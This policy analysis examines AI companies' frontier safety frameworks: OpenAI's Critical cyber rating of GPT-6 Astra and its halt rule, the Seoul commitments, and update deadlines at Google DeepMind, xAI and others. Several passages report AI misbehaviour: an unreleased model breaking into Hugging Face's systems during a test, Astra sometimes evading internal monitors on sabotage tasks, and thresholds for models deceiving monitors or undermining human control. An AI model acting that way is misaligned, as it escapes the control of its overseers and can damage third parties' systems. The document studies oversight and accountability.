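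OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced the rating on 1 September, used the 2025 definition of Critical and linked the words "Preparedness Framework" to OpenAI's April 2025 announcement. Nothing in these documents suggests that OpenAI edited the framework in between, though it could have done so without announcing it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, uses the Critical definition for its own highest tier of cyber risk but has no halt rule. It bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high. OpenAI designated this document as its framework under California's frontier AI law, so the halt rule stayed in the Preparedness Framework, which is the company's own policy.

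OpenAI later rated a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical as well. Comparing that model's system card with a dated change log for the framework would show whether the promised rewrite had taken effect by then.

### From first warning to release

Shortly before Astra's rating, another unreleased OpenAI model, during a test of its hacking ability, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was already tightening its research security when it received Astra's test results.

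| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | Adopted the halt rule and said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical |
| February 2026 | Deployed the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity |
| Before 7 August 2026 | Trained and tested Astra internally, starting on a date it has not given |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and published its first list of stricter controls |
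| 18 August | Described those controls in more detail and promised to revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical, set out what the safeguards had to achieve, and judged them sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra with a system card |

OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. A halt rule gives a developer a reason to delay admitting that a model has crossed the threshold, but OpenAI made its doubts public within a day.

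The descriptions of the safeguards were therefore published before the formal rating, but probably not before Astra had the ability. Astra must have gained most of its skill during earlier training, under older controls, so a halt that starts with a test result comes too late for that period. A forecast could have triggered a halt earlier. The 2025 framework called for additional safeguards during development for any model that OpenAI forecast would reach Critical. An internal forecast dated before August would show whether OpenAI had expected Astra to reach that level.

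### Did OpenAI halt development?

The answer depends partly on when the rule began to apply. The fairer starting date is 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold, though one could argue for 1 September, when OpenAI first said that Astra met it. OpenAI had written in May that it treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, and it tightened the controls on Astra as soon as it reached that point.

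That day, OpenAI paused only the internal Astra activities that did not yet meet its strengthened security controls. By 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some of Astra's training and testing met the new requirements, but a significant number of other workloads were still paused. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.

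OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. This is weak evidence that it followed the halt rule, because OpenAI described the pause as a response to the Hugging Face incident. The pause covered certain training for Astra, and smaller-scale work continued afterwards under stricter controls.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence. The rule required a halt only until the company had specified its Critical controls. If it had done so by 7 August, pausing every activity that fell short of those controls went further than the rule required. OpenAI also reported that its caution caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

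OpenAI's specification seems to have been unfinished on 7 August. The list from that date named types of control, such as isolated testing environments and stronger protection for the model's weights, but gave no measure of how strong they had to be. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the weeks since the Hugging Face incident, a period that includes 7 August. In September, OpenAI said it had held back certain larger runs while it "established higher bars" for the safety and security of their training environment.

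The public documents are consistent with two accounts. OpenAI may still have been writing the Critical standard while smaller Astra runs continued, which would have broken the rule on a plain reading. Or it may have finished a standard for the smaller runs and still been writing a tougher one for the larger runs, which would be easier to defend.

Comparing a dated record of when OpenAI's leadership adopted the Critical standard with a log of Astra's training would settle the question. Part of this record should exist, because OpenAI committed to documenting the reports and decisions of the internal group that reviews its safeguards. Employees may ask for a summary of that group's recommendations, but the framework does not give outsiders that right.

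OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework first, but it did not. On 18 August, it wrote that it needed a broader approach than "the current Preparedness Framework" and would revise the document. Sixteen days later, it released Astra under the old text. Because OpenAI had stated only an expectation, this was a failed forecast more than a broken promise. Still, AI Lab Watch had pointed out in 2025 that the Critical standard was missing.

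OpenAI presents the framework as having worked. It wrote on 7 August that it had created the framework to help it notice new abilities and plan its response "as those capabilities emerge". It also pointed to June 2025, when it had set out extra safeguards as its models approached High capability in biology. On this view, the framework is supposed to let OpenAI plan when a capability appears. That position is coherent, but waiting until then loses the main benefit of writing safeguards early.

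### What the safeguards are, and who approved them

OpenAI wrote on 1 September that Astra's safeguards had to guard against malicious people using the model to attack well-defended systems, and against the model taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. The second danger exists inside the company as well as after release.

For its own work on Astra, OpenAI keeps the model in isolated computing environments with restricted network access and encrypts saved copies. Staff could use a new Astra model widely only after it had passed tests of its behaviour and gone through a period of restricted use. Automated systems monitor the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing in the monitoring system. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false,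 they are expected to pause the activity. The company estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

For outside users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added automated checks on conversations, and at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Tested without its additional safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of one set of attempts to get past its refusals, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

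According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for public launch after a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI's own leaders. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members and can decide without it. A board committee can review decisions, and the full board can reverse them. The system card publicly summarizes the internal safeguards report but omits, among other things, details that could help attackers. OpenAI has said less about who approved restarting the large training run on 28 August.

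Four private organisations looked for ways around the safeguards against misuse and found none serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. This is useful evidence about release, but little evidence of whether the company could safely contain Astra during development. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' behaviour, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Such a check could have tested the Critical safeguards before release, but the pilot began more than two months after it.

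OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. Without such instructions, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. The evasions don't show that the safeguards failed, but they make an outside judgement of whether the safeguards are "sufficient" more valuable, because OpenAI relies on monitoring to catch whatever its other measures miss.

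### Was Critical the right rating?

The evidence for the rating is strong, though one early outside test was mixed. OpenAI's experts found that Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system without expert guidance. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra before release, found that it solved 86 of 226 realistic challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI reported that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and that Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Because the Critical definition depends on performance against well-defended systems, those results left some doubt about the rating.

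OpenAI's browser test removes some of that doubt. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the released product's protections. When they asked it to adapt its attack to the official release, it succeeded after another 12 hours. The test measured what the model could do, so it cannot show whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough.

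### The other Critical thresholds

The same halt rule still covers the other two abilities in the 2025 framework. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI came closer to a next-level duty, writing that by the time a model reached High, the company would need to have made "significant progress" on the safety and security investments required at Critical. Astra had not reached High in that category.

In biology, Astra stayed at High, scoring below the provisional Critical threshold on all four of OpenAI's current tests for that level. OpenAI has begun preparing for models that reach Critical in biology. It is developing four detailed threat scenarios, and it held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders that helped expand its list of possible safeguards. OpenAI did not publish a safeguards standard for Critical in cybersecurity before a model reached that level, but it could still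 do so in biology by turning this list into one.

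## What did the Seoul commitments require after the first framework was published?

After a company published its first framework, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments required it to keep working on safety and to report on that work. They neither required revisions to the framework nor set an interval for updates. Companies first made these commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twenty have signed, and twelve of those had published a framework by December 2025. At least five of the twelve have revised theirs.

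### One deadline for everyone

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote their own promises about higher risk levels and could amend them alone. The Seoul commitments, announced by the British and South Korean governments, were a single text for all signatories. The first sixteen companies to sign were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, xAI and Zhipu AI.

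The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gained new signatories on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the chipmaker Nvidia, the coding start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories.

Each signatory agreed to publish a "safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France, showing how it had met the commitments. The quotation is from AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an archive of AI laws and policies. The summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, so the original sixteen signatories had almost nine months to write a framework, and the four that joined later had three days from the announcement that they had joined.

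This promise named a document and a date, which made it easy to check. No other promise in the text has a date.

### What each clause requires

The text has an introduction and eight numbered clauses. The table separates duties to write something in the framework from duties to keep working or reporting.

| Part of the text | What a signatory promised | Must it change its published framework later? |
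|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Publish a framework by the Paris summit | No, it must write one once |
| Introduction | If its approach evolves, explain how and why in public updates | No, but it must disclose a change of approach |
| Introduction | Implement "current best practices", such as staged attacks on its own models and protection of unreleased weights | No, it must keep working |
| I | Assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | No, it must keep working |
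| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and monitor how close its models are to them | No, it must set them once and keep monitoring |
| III | Explain how it will choose and apply safeguards | No, it must explain this once |
| IV | Set out what it will do at a threshold, and not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep risk below it | No, it must write the process once and then follow it |
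| V | Keep investing in its ability to carry out clauses I to IV, look for further safeguards as needed, and take account of emerging best practice | No, it must keep working |
| VI | Follow clauses I to V, keep internal governance under review, and assign staff and resources | No, it must keep working and reviewing |
| VII | Be publicly transparent about implementation, apart from risky or commercially sensitive details | No, it must keep reporting |
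| VIII | Explain how, if at all, outsiders help to assess its models, its framework and its compliance | No, it must keep reporting |

Clause V comes closest to a duty to strengthen a framework. Signatories agreed to "continually invest in advancing their ability" to assess risks, define thresholds and make safeguards effective. But a company could improve its ability every year, for example by hiring more biologists and building better tests, and still leave its framework as it was in February 2025.

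Under the same clause, a signatory should have processes to identify additional safeguards "as needed to ensure risks remain below the pre-defined thresholds". The company decides when they are needed, and the clause covers identifying safeguards but not applying them. Clause IV partly makes up for this, because each company agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the model's risk below the threshold.

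Together, the two clauses could force a company to strengthen its safeguards considerably, because as its models become more capable, it needs more protection to stay below a fixed threshold. However, clause II does not prevent the company from raising the threshold and keeping its existing safeguards. It should seek input on the change from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and it would have to explain the change publicly.

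Clause V also commits signatories only to "take into account" emerging best practice, so a company could study a rival's better safeguard and reasonably decide not to adopt it. The introduction uses the stronger verb "implement", but applies it to a list of activities, such as red-teaming, labelling AI-made images and paying outsiders to report flaws, none of which involves rewriting a framework.

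Clause VI requires companies to continuously review their "internal accountability and governance frameworks", which means their arrangements for assigning responsibility inside the company. It does not cover the published safety framework, and even if it did, it would only require companies to review that framework, not strengthen it.

The commitments' provisions on publication and transparency support a duty to keep the public informed, but not a duty to update the framework itself. One can argue that they imply a duty to update, because signatories agreed to demonstrate their compliance by publishing a framework, and a document describing tests and safeguards that a company abandoned two years ago demonstrates very little. Clause VII also requires continuing transparency. But a company could keep the public informed through a model card, the technical summary that accompanies a new model,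 without updating its framework.

A signatory could have published a reasonable framework on 9 February 2025 and never edited it. If it tested each new model, stayed below its thresholds and reported the results, it would be hard to name a clause of the Seoul commitments that it had broken by the end of 2026. By then, its models would be far more capable than any it had when it wrote the framework, and the framework might have no rules for some of their new abilities.

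The definition of frontier AI further reduces what some signatories must do. The commitments apply only to highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company whose models fall behind the most advanced ones can argue that clauses I to VIII no longer apply to it, although it would still have had to publish a framework by February 2025.

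### How many companies published a framework?

METR had counted twelve published frameworks by March 2025 and gave the same total in December 2025. The count would not include any framework that the remaining companies published in 2026.

| Record | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Published, probably by the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | 10 |
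| Published only a draft at around the deadline | xAI | 1 |
| Published, probably a few weeks late | Nvidia | 1 |
| Published a different kind of document | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
| No framework found | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 6 |

The dates for xAI and Nvidia are the least certain. The xAI draft that METR linked to has 20 February 2025 in its file name, ten days after the summit opened, though xAI may have released an earlier copy.

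Counts of the companies that failed to publish a framework range from six to ten, mostly because the counts used different criteria. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of frameworks, names six signatories without one and treats IBM and Samsung separately. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for on-device AI. METR had earlier described both companies' publications as "similar documents" written in response to the Seoul commitments.

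*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories failed to honour the commitment, including all three Chinese ones. This matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung count as failures. IBM probably should, because signatories promised a framework focused on severe risks, but Samsung's case is less clear.

The count of ten comes from The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit that tracked the original sixteen signatories. Nine days after the deadline, it reported that ten of them had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise, and it gave six of those ten an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cited the same tracker as showing six companies in full compliance, four in partial compliance and six falling short.

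These figures fit METR's fairly well. Ten of the original sixteen companies appear on METR's list of published frameworks. The other six, which are probably the six that received an F, are IBM, Samsung and four companies that published nothing. The Midas Project included Meta and xAI among the ten companies that it said fell short, although both published something, so it must have judged content as well as publication. "Full compliance" is a generous description of the rest, because no company received a grade above B- and the Midas Project found vague risk thresholds even at OpenAI and Microsoft.

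METR's comparison of the frameworks also shows gaps in content. By its reading in December 2025, nine of the twelve had capability thresholds and nine had conditions for halting deployment. Cohere's had neither, and it also lacked conditions for halting development. The Seoul text allows a company to define thresholds by something other than capability, so the missing capability thresholds alone don't prove a breach. The missing conditions for halting are harder to reconcile with clause IV, which required explicit processes for a model that reaches a threshold.

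### How many have revised it since?

At least five of the twelve companies have updated their frameworks. In March 2025, METR listed update dates for the frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and by December it also listed them for OpenAI and xAI. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, adds Meta to these four as companies that had published and updated fuller frameworks. METR's December index showed no update for the other seven (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and Nvidia), though some of them may have revised their frameworks in 2026.

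Anthropic has revised its framework most often. METR's *Published company policies* lists eight versions after the September 2023 original, all published after the Seoul summit. xAI's version is a borderline case because it replaced a draft. It could count as an update or as late delivery of the framework that was due in February.

At least one of these revisions, xAI's, seems to have strengthened the framework in two respects and weakened it in a third. Between March and December 2025, METR added xAI to its lists of frameworks with conditions for halting deployment and with accountability measures, but removed it from the list of frameworks that state when and how often developers will test their models. This comparison assumes that METR applied the same standard both times.

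Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the Future of Life Institute's conclusion that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. The Seoul text permits companies to loosen their approach, and requires the same public explanation whether they loosen or tighten it.

It is also doubtful that the Seoul commitments caused the revisions. The Future of Life Institute linked the 2026 updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. METR found that all twelve frameworks have some provision for updates, and a company that revises its framework may be following that provision, preparing for a new law, or both.

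### Who was supposed to check?

The Seoul text did not put anyone in charge of checking whether companies complied. Under Clause VII, companies should share the details they cannot make public with trusted actors, including their home governments "or appointed body, as appropriate". Governments can therefore receive this information, but none took on a duty to examine it or to announce who had complied.

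An earlier agreement had already given reason to worry about voluntary promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that four major developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit to let governments test their models before release. *Politico* reported in April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. The British technology ministry said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary commitments were enough.

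According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed at Seoul to work together on shared thresholds for severe risk. Clause II of the companies' commitments required their thresholds to align with relevant international agreements, so a shared threshold would have given outsiders a standard to compare them with. Without a shared threshold, each company largely sets its own.

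#### Paris, February 2025

The summit that served as the deadline barely addressed the commitments. In the final statement, published by the Council of the EU, the participants wrote, "we note the voluntary commitments launched there", referring to Bletchley Park and Seoul. eTrade for all, a partnership that works on digital trade and development, explained that in diplomatic language "noting" something is just short of ignoring it and far from endorsing it.

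The United Kingdom, one of the governments behind the Seoul text, did not support even this sentence. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that 61 countries and regional blocs signed the Paris statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Britain objected in part that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance.

Three days before the summit, the OECD had launched a tool for developers to report on their safety work. It was the nearest thing to an official reporting system, and several Seoul signatories supported it, but MLex reported that it covered the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct rather than the Seoul commitments.

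#### New Delhi, February 2026

The next summit produced new promises instead of following up the old ones. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments as voluntary agreements with two core parts. In one, companies agreed to publish anonymised information about how people use their systems, and the other concerned testing AI in more languages and settings.

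Perrigo (2026) noted in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that these commitments did not overtly mention the earlier summits' work on AI risks. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, called them a retreat from Seoul and pointed out that several signatories had still not published the frameworks they promised in 2024. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) observed that the Delhi summit also created no means of enforcement.

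Some Seoul signatories have since made another voluntary promise, to the White House. In September 2026, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. Independent audits would address a weakness of the Seoul text, which only requires companies to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all".

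No official body checked compliance, so civil society groups tracked it. They can easily see whether a company has published a document, but not whether the company follows it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) rated the frameworks of Anthropic and xAI as substantially implemented, based on the companies' own survey answers. It could not establish how far Google DeepMind and Meta had implemented theirs.

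### Did the commitments work?

The best evidence in their favour is the timing of the frameworks. When the companies signed in May 2024, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were known to have one. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found at least twelve, more than half of them announced in 2025. Several came out within days of the Paris deadline. For example, the file name of Amazon's framework suggests that the company was still finishing the text on 9 February, the day before the summit.

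The Seoul commitments probably explain why Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published frameworks within the same few weeks. No law yet required them to publish, and it seems unlikely that all five would have chosen that timing independently. Some frameworks would surely have appeared without Seoul. Magic released its policy in 2024, before it signed, and customers or investors might eventually have asked Microsoft and Amazon for something similar.

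*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post from the week of the summit, called the text nearly the best commitment possible, short of every company adopting a specific policy. It also warned that people paid "almost no attention" to what the existing frameworks said or whether companies followed them. That warning applies even more to the continuing duties, because outsiders would have to study each company's conduct for years to see whether it kept them.

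At least six companies plainly missed the first deadline, so the view that the commitments are too vague for anyone to breach is wrong about that deadline. The text set no penalty for missing it, and governments did not publicly call the companies to account at the next two summits.

The charge of vagueness is much stronger for the continuing duties, as a dispute over Google shows. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that 60 British lawmakers had signed an open letter accusing the company of violating the Seoul commitments. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, and published a six-page card three weeks later. The lawmakers called this a "failure to honour" the company's promises, but Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling them.

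It is unclear from the text whether Google broke its commitment. Google had promised to "publicly report model or system capabilities" but set no deadline, so a report three weeks after release arguably complies. Clause I required Google to assess the model's risks before deployment, which it may have done without publishing the results. The lawmakers can fairly say that people who read such a promise expect the report by the time they can use the model, and that was probably the spirit of the commitment.

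The lawmakers had a stronger case under clause VIII, which requires signatories to explain how governments are involved. They complained that Google had refused to confirm whether bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) had taken part in testing, and refusing to answer does not meet that requirement. In its reply to Nolan that August, Google DeepMind named the institute as one of its testers, but the quoted statement did not specify whether the testing came before the release.

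The letter asked Google to define deployment as when the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name its outside testers and the dates of their work. The Seoul text contains none of these details. With them, an outsider could have judged the Gemini case by checking dates and testers' names.

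## Which companies set themselves update deadlines, and did they meet them?

Google DeepMind and xAI are the main companies besides Anthropic that set deadlines for something the public could see. Google DeepMind says it put its first framework into practice on time, and it has since published new versions more than once a year. xAI promised a revised framework within three months and took about six. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 also set intervals, but mainly for reviewing or discussing their frameworks, which they can do in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have.

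### What the update clauses promise

METR quoted each company's update clause in its December 2025 comparison. The table gives nine of these clauses, using later wording for Google DeepMind. The last column shows how each revision affected the thresholds and safeguards that the company had left for later.

| Company | Interval or trigger | Verb | Revisions and their effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | At least once a year, or sooner if it doubts the framework is adequate | "Updated" in 2025, "reviewed" since April 2026 | 4 February 2025: strengthened. 22 September 2025: added a risk, left a gap open. 17 April 2026: mixed |
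| OpenAI | At least once a year | "Review and potentially update" | 15 April 2025: mixed. In August 2026 it promised a rewrite |
| xAI | Three months in the February 2025 drafts, no interval in August 2025 | "Release an updated version", later "review and adjust" | 20 August 2025: wider scope, loose wording. 31 December 2025 and 30 June 2026: effect unclear |
| Meta | None | "Expect to update" | One by summer 2026, effect unclear |
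| Microsoft | Every six months | Discuss how the framework may need to be "improved" | None by December 2025 |
| Amazon | At least once a year, and after significant technological developments | "Revisit" and "update it as necessary" | None by December 2025 |
| G42 | Once a year, and when a model reaches a threshold | External "review", and "update" at a threshold | None by December 2025 |
| Nvidia | "Regularly" | "Reviewed and updated" | None by December 2025 |
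| Magic | Evidence that more capable models are safe | "May update" its threshold upward | None by December 2025 |

Amazon is unusual in stating what its annual update should achieve. It will revise the framework as necessary to keep its protocols "appropriately robust", though Amazon decides what is necessary. Microsoft uses the most promising verb, "improved", but commits only to holding a discussion every six months. Three of those discussions were due by December 2026, and the clause does not require Microsoft to publish the conclusions.

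G42's annual review is more demanding, because outsiders must carry it out and compare the company's practices with industry standards. Amazon and G42 both published their frameworks around February 2025, so their first annual reviews were due in early 2026. The lack of a revision by December 2025 therefore does not show that either company was late.

Magic also promised to develop detailed tests for the dangers it has identified, including cyberattacks and automated AI research, before it deploys frontier coding models. This duty has a clear trigger, and anyone could check at release whether Magic had met it if the company published the tests.

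#### OpenAI's annual review

OpenAI adopted its annual clause in April 2025, in the second version of its framework. The first version dates from 18 December 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, so the second came almost sixteen months later, longer than the one-year interval OpenAI then set itself.

The first review under the new clause was due by 15 April 2026. OpenAI was still using the 2025 framework that August, when it promised a rewrite. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI never reviewed the framework, or reviewed it in April, found it good enough, and changed its mind within four months.

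The 2025 revision is hard to assess. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) it had strengthened its requirements for reducing risk "in practice". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the greater attention to misaligned models used inside the company, but objected that the sections on safeguards gave no level of assurance and so weren't "much of a commitment". The revision also replaced the old deadline for Critical safeguards with a halt rule.

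Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. Five months later, Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework.

### Google DeepMind's plan for early 2025

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 May 2024, listed seven capability thresholds, which the company calls critical capability levels. It also described tiers of security measures and of deployment measures, which limit what users can get from a model, but it did not match the thresholds to these tiers. The company aimed to have the framework "implemented by early 2025", well before it expected the risks to materialise.

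On 4 February 2025, within its deadline, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had built the framework into its processes for evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0. It published version 2.0 of the framework the same day. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted that this was a week before the Paris summit, which was also the deadline set at Seoul.

The evidence that Google DeepMind met the target is its own statement, and the company had never defined "implemented". Implementing the framework includes evaluating models under it and having safeguards ready for a dangerous model, and the company had left much of the work on safeguards for later.

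#### What became of the list of future work

Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* ended with a list of issues that the company aimed to address in later versions. That list can be compared with version 3.1 (2026), published on 17 April 2026. Version 3.1 was still the newest edition on 23 September, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability*.

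| Left for later in May 2024 | Position in version 3.1 |
|---|---|
| Match each critical level to a level of security | Delivered, as recommendations |
| Match each critical level to a level of deployment safeguards | Not delivered; a review process takes the place of fixed levels |
| Cover chemical, radiological and nuclear risks | Delivered, in one threshold that also covers biology |
| Cover misaligned AI | Partly delivered |
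| Add higher critical levels | Not delivered; all five critical levels carry the number 1 |
| Decide when to alert outside bodies | Partly delivered; the company aims to inform governments of an unmitigated, material risk to public safety |

The work on security progressed the most. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended a security level for each threshold. Version 3.0, dated 22 September 2025, recommended Security Level 2 for models that reached the weapons, cyber or manipulation thresholds. That level, on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND, should stop most opportunistic professional thieves. Version 3.1 raised the recommendation to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

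This is a real gain, but the extra measures, such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response, are examples of what the level "may include". The company can also depart from the recommendation if it judges the existing security adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers apply to similar models.

Google DeepMind dropped the deployment ladder from its framework. At the second rung, the company would have set a limit on the number of incidents in advance, and released the model only after a team of testers had shown that the safeguards could meet it. Under version 3.1, it releases a model once an internal body finds the remaining risk "acceptable". That judgement can take into account whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker protection. Google DeepMind had called the ladder illustrative in the first version, so it broke no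 promise by dropping it, but an outsider could have checked a preset limit much more easily than an internal judgement.

The promised higher levels are hard to judge from their numbering. Version 1.0 had a second level for AI research, reached when a model could automate the whole research process at a fraction of human cost. The level that replaced it, now numbered level 1, is reached when a model can replace any one of Google's teams working on AI capabilities at about the same cost. A model would reach this level sooner, so the new threshold is stricter.

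Google DeepMind's threshold for speeding up research moved the other way. In 2024 it covered a model that could significantly accelerate a leading laboratory if widely used, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. Since version 3.0 it has covered a model that has been used to accelerate AI development, making progress substantially faster. The new threshold has no figure and gives less warning, because it is met only after the acceleration has happened. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds a little below each critical level, which restores some of that warning.

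#### The safeguards left as "future work"

Version 3.0 contained two levels for misaligned AI, both marked as illustrative. At the first, a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company cannot rule out the model seriously undermining human control. The company suggested using an automated monitor to read the model's written reasoning. At the second level, the model is capable enough that this monitoring is no longer sufficient to rule out that risk, and the company listed the safeguards as "Future work".

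Version 3.1 did not fill this gap. It kept the first level, almost word for word, as one of two new "tracked" levels, and removed the second. The company wrote in its change log that it had merged the misalignment section with the AI research section, but did not mention removing the second level.

In 2025, Google DeepMind promised nothing definite for models at the first level. The new text requires the company to assess their remaining risk periodically, including the risk from sensitive internal uses, and to add safeguards if it finds that risk unacceptable. But the company also placed the level in a tier meant for "significant but not severe" harm, which is odd for models that might undermine human control. Models in that tier don't need a safety case, the written argument that severe risks are acceptably low.

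The company's thresholds for AI research now also serve as the higher tier for misalignment, with stronger safeguards attached, which addresses some of the risk. But a model might learn to deceive a monitor well before it can replace a research team, and version 3.1 has no threshold or safeguards for that ability. A careful periodic assessment might still catch the problem, since the company must consider how good its defences are.

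Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework adds that the company cannot always anticipate the right safeguards for models beyond the current frontier, so specific measures "may be determined when a T/CCL is reached", meaning a tracked or critical capability level. In 2024, the company said that if a model triggered early warnings before safeguards were ready, it would pause deployment or development, or add protocols, so that no model reached a critical level without appropriate security. Version 3.1 does not include this statement. It still sets conditions for continuing and recommends security levels in advance, but the company can now wait to choose the concrete measures until a model has the capability. OpenAI took much the same position on its Critical level.

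The current version of the framework also drops the fixed testing schedule. Under the first version, the company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. The current version requires a full assessment before a new model's first external release, and another if a later version of the model is materially more capable.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, judged it an improvement overall, mostly because of the tracked levels and the higher security standard. It also criticised the continued reliance on internal judgement and called the new governance section thin. That section is one paragraph long and names no committee or responsible officer.

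There is some public evidence that Google DeepMind uses the tracked levels it added. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company's October safety report on that model, separately assesses the model against the levels for weapons and for loss of control.

### xAI's three-month promise

The file name of xAI's first draft Risk Management Framework (2025) is dated 10 February, the day the Paris summit opened. In the draft, xAI wrote, "We plan to release an updated version of this policy within three months." The company expected the draft to apply only to "future models not currently in development".

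Ten days later, xAI (2025) repeated the promise word for word in a second draft. The deadline was therefore 10 May, or 20 May if counted from the second draft, and xAI missed both dates.

The Midas Project noticed that xAI had missed its first deadline, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy*. Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025) gave the two main complaints about the draft, which were that it covered only unspecified future models and did not explain how xAI would identify and apply safeguards. It also cited a study in which SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies, called xAI's risk management "very weak". xAI had not addressed the missed deadline when TipRanks' *xAI misses deadline for AI safety framework amidst criticism* appeared.

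xAI's revised framework (xAI, 2025) is dated 20 August, about six months after the first draft. The update took roughly twice as long as promised. xAI addressed the complaint about scope by applying the new version to the development and release of "AI models such as Grok", its existing chatbot, with no exemption for current models.

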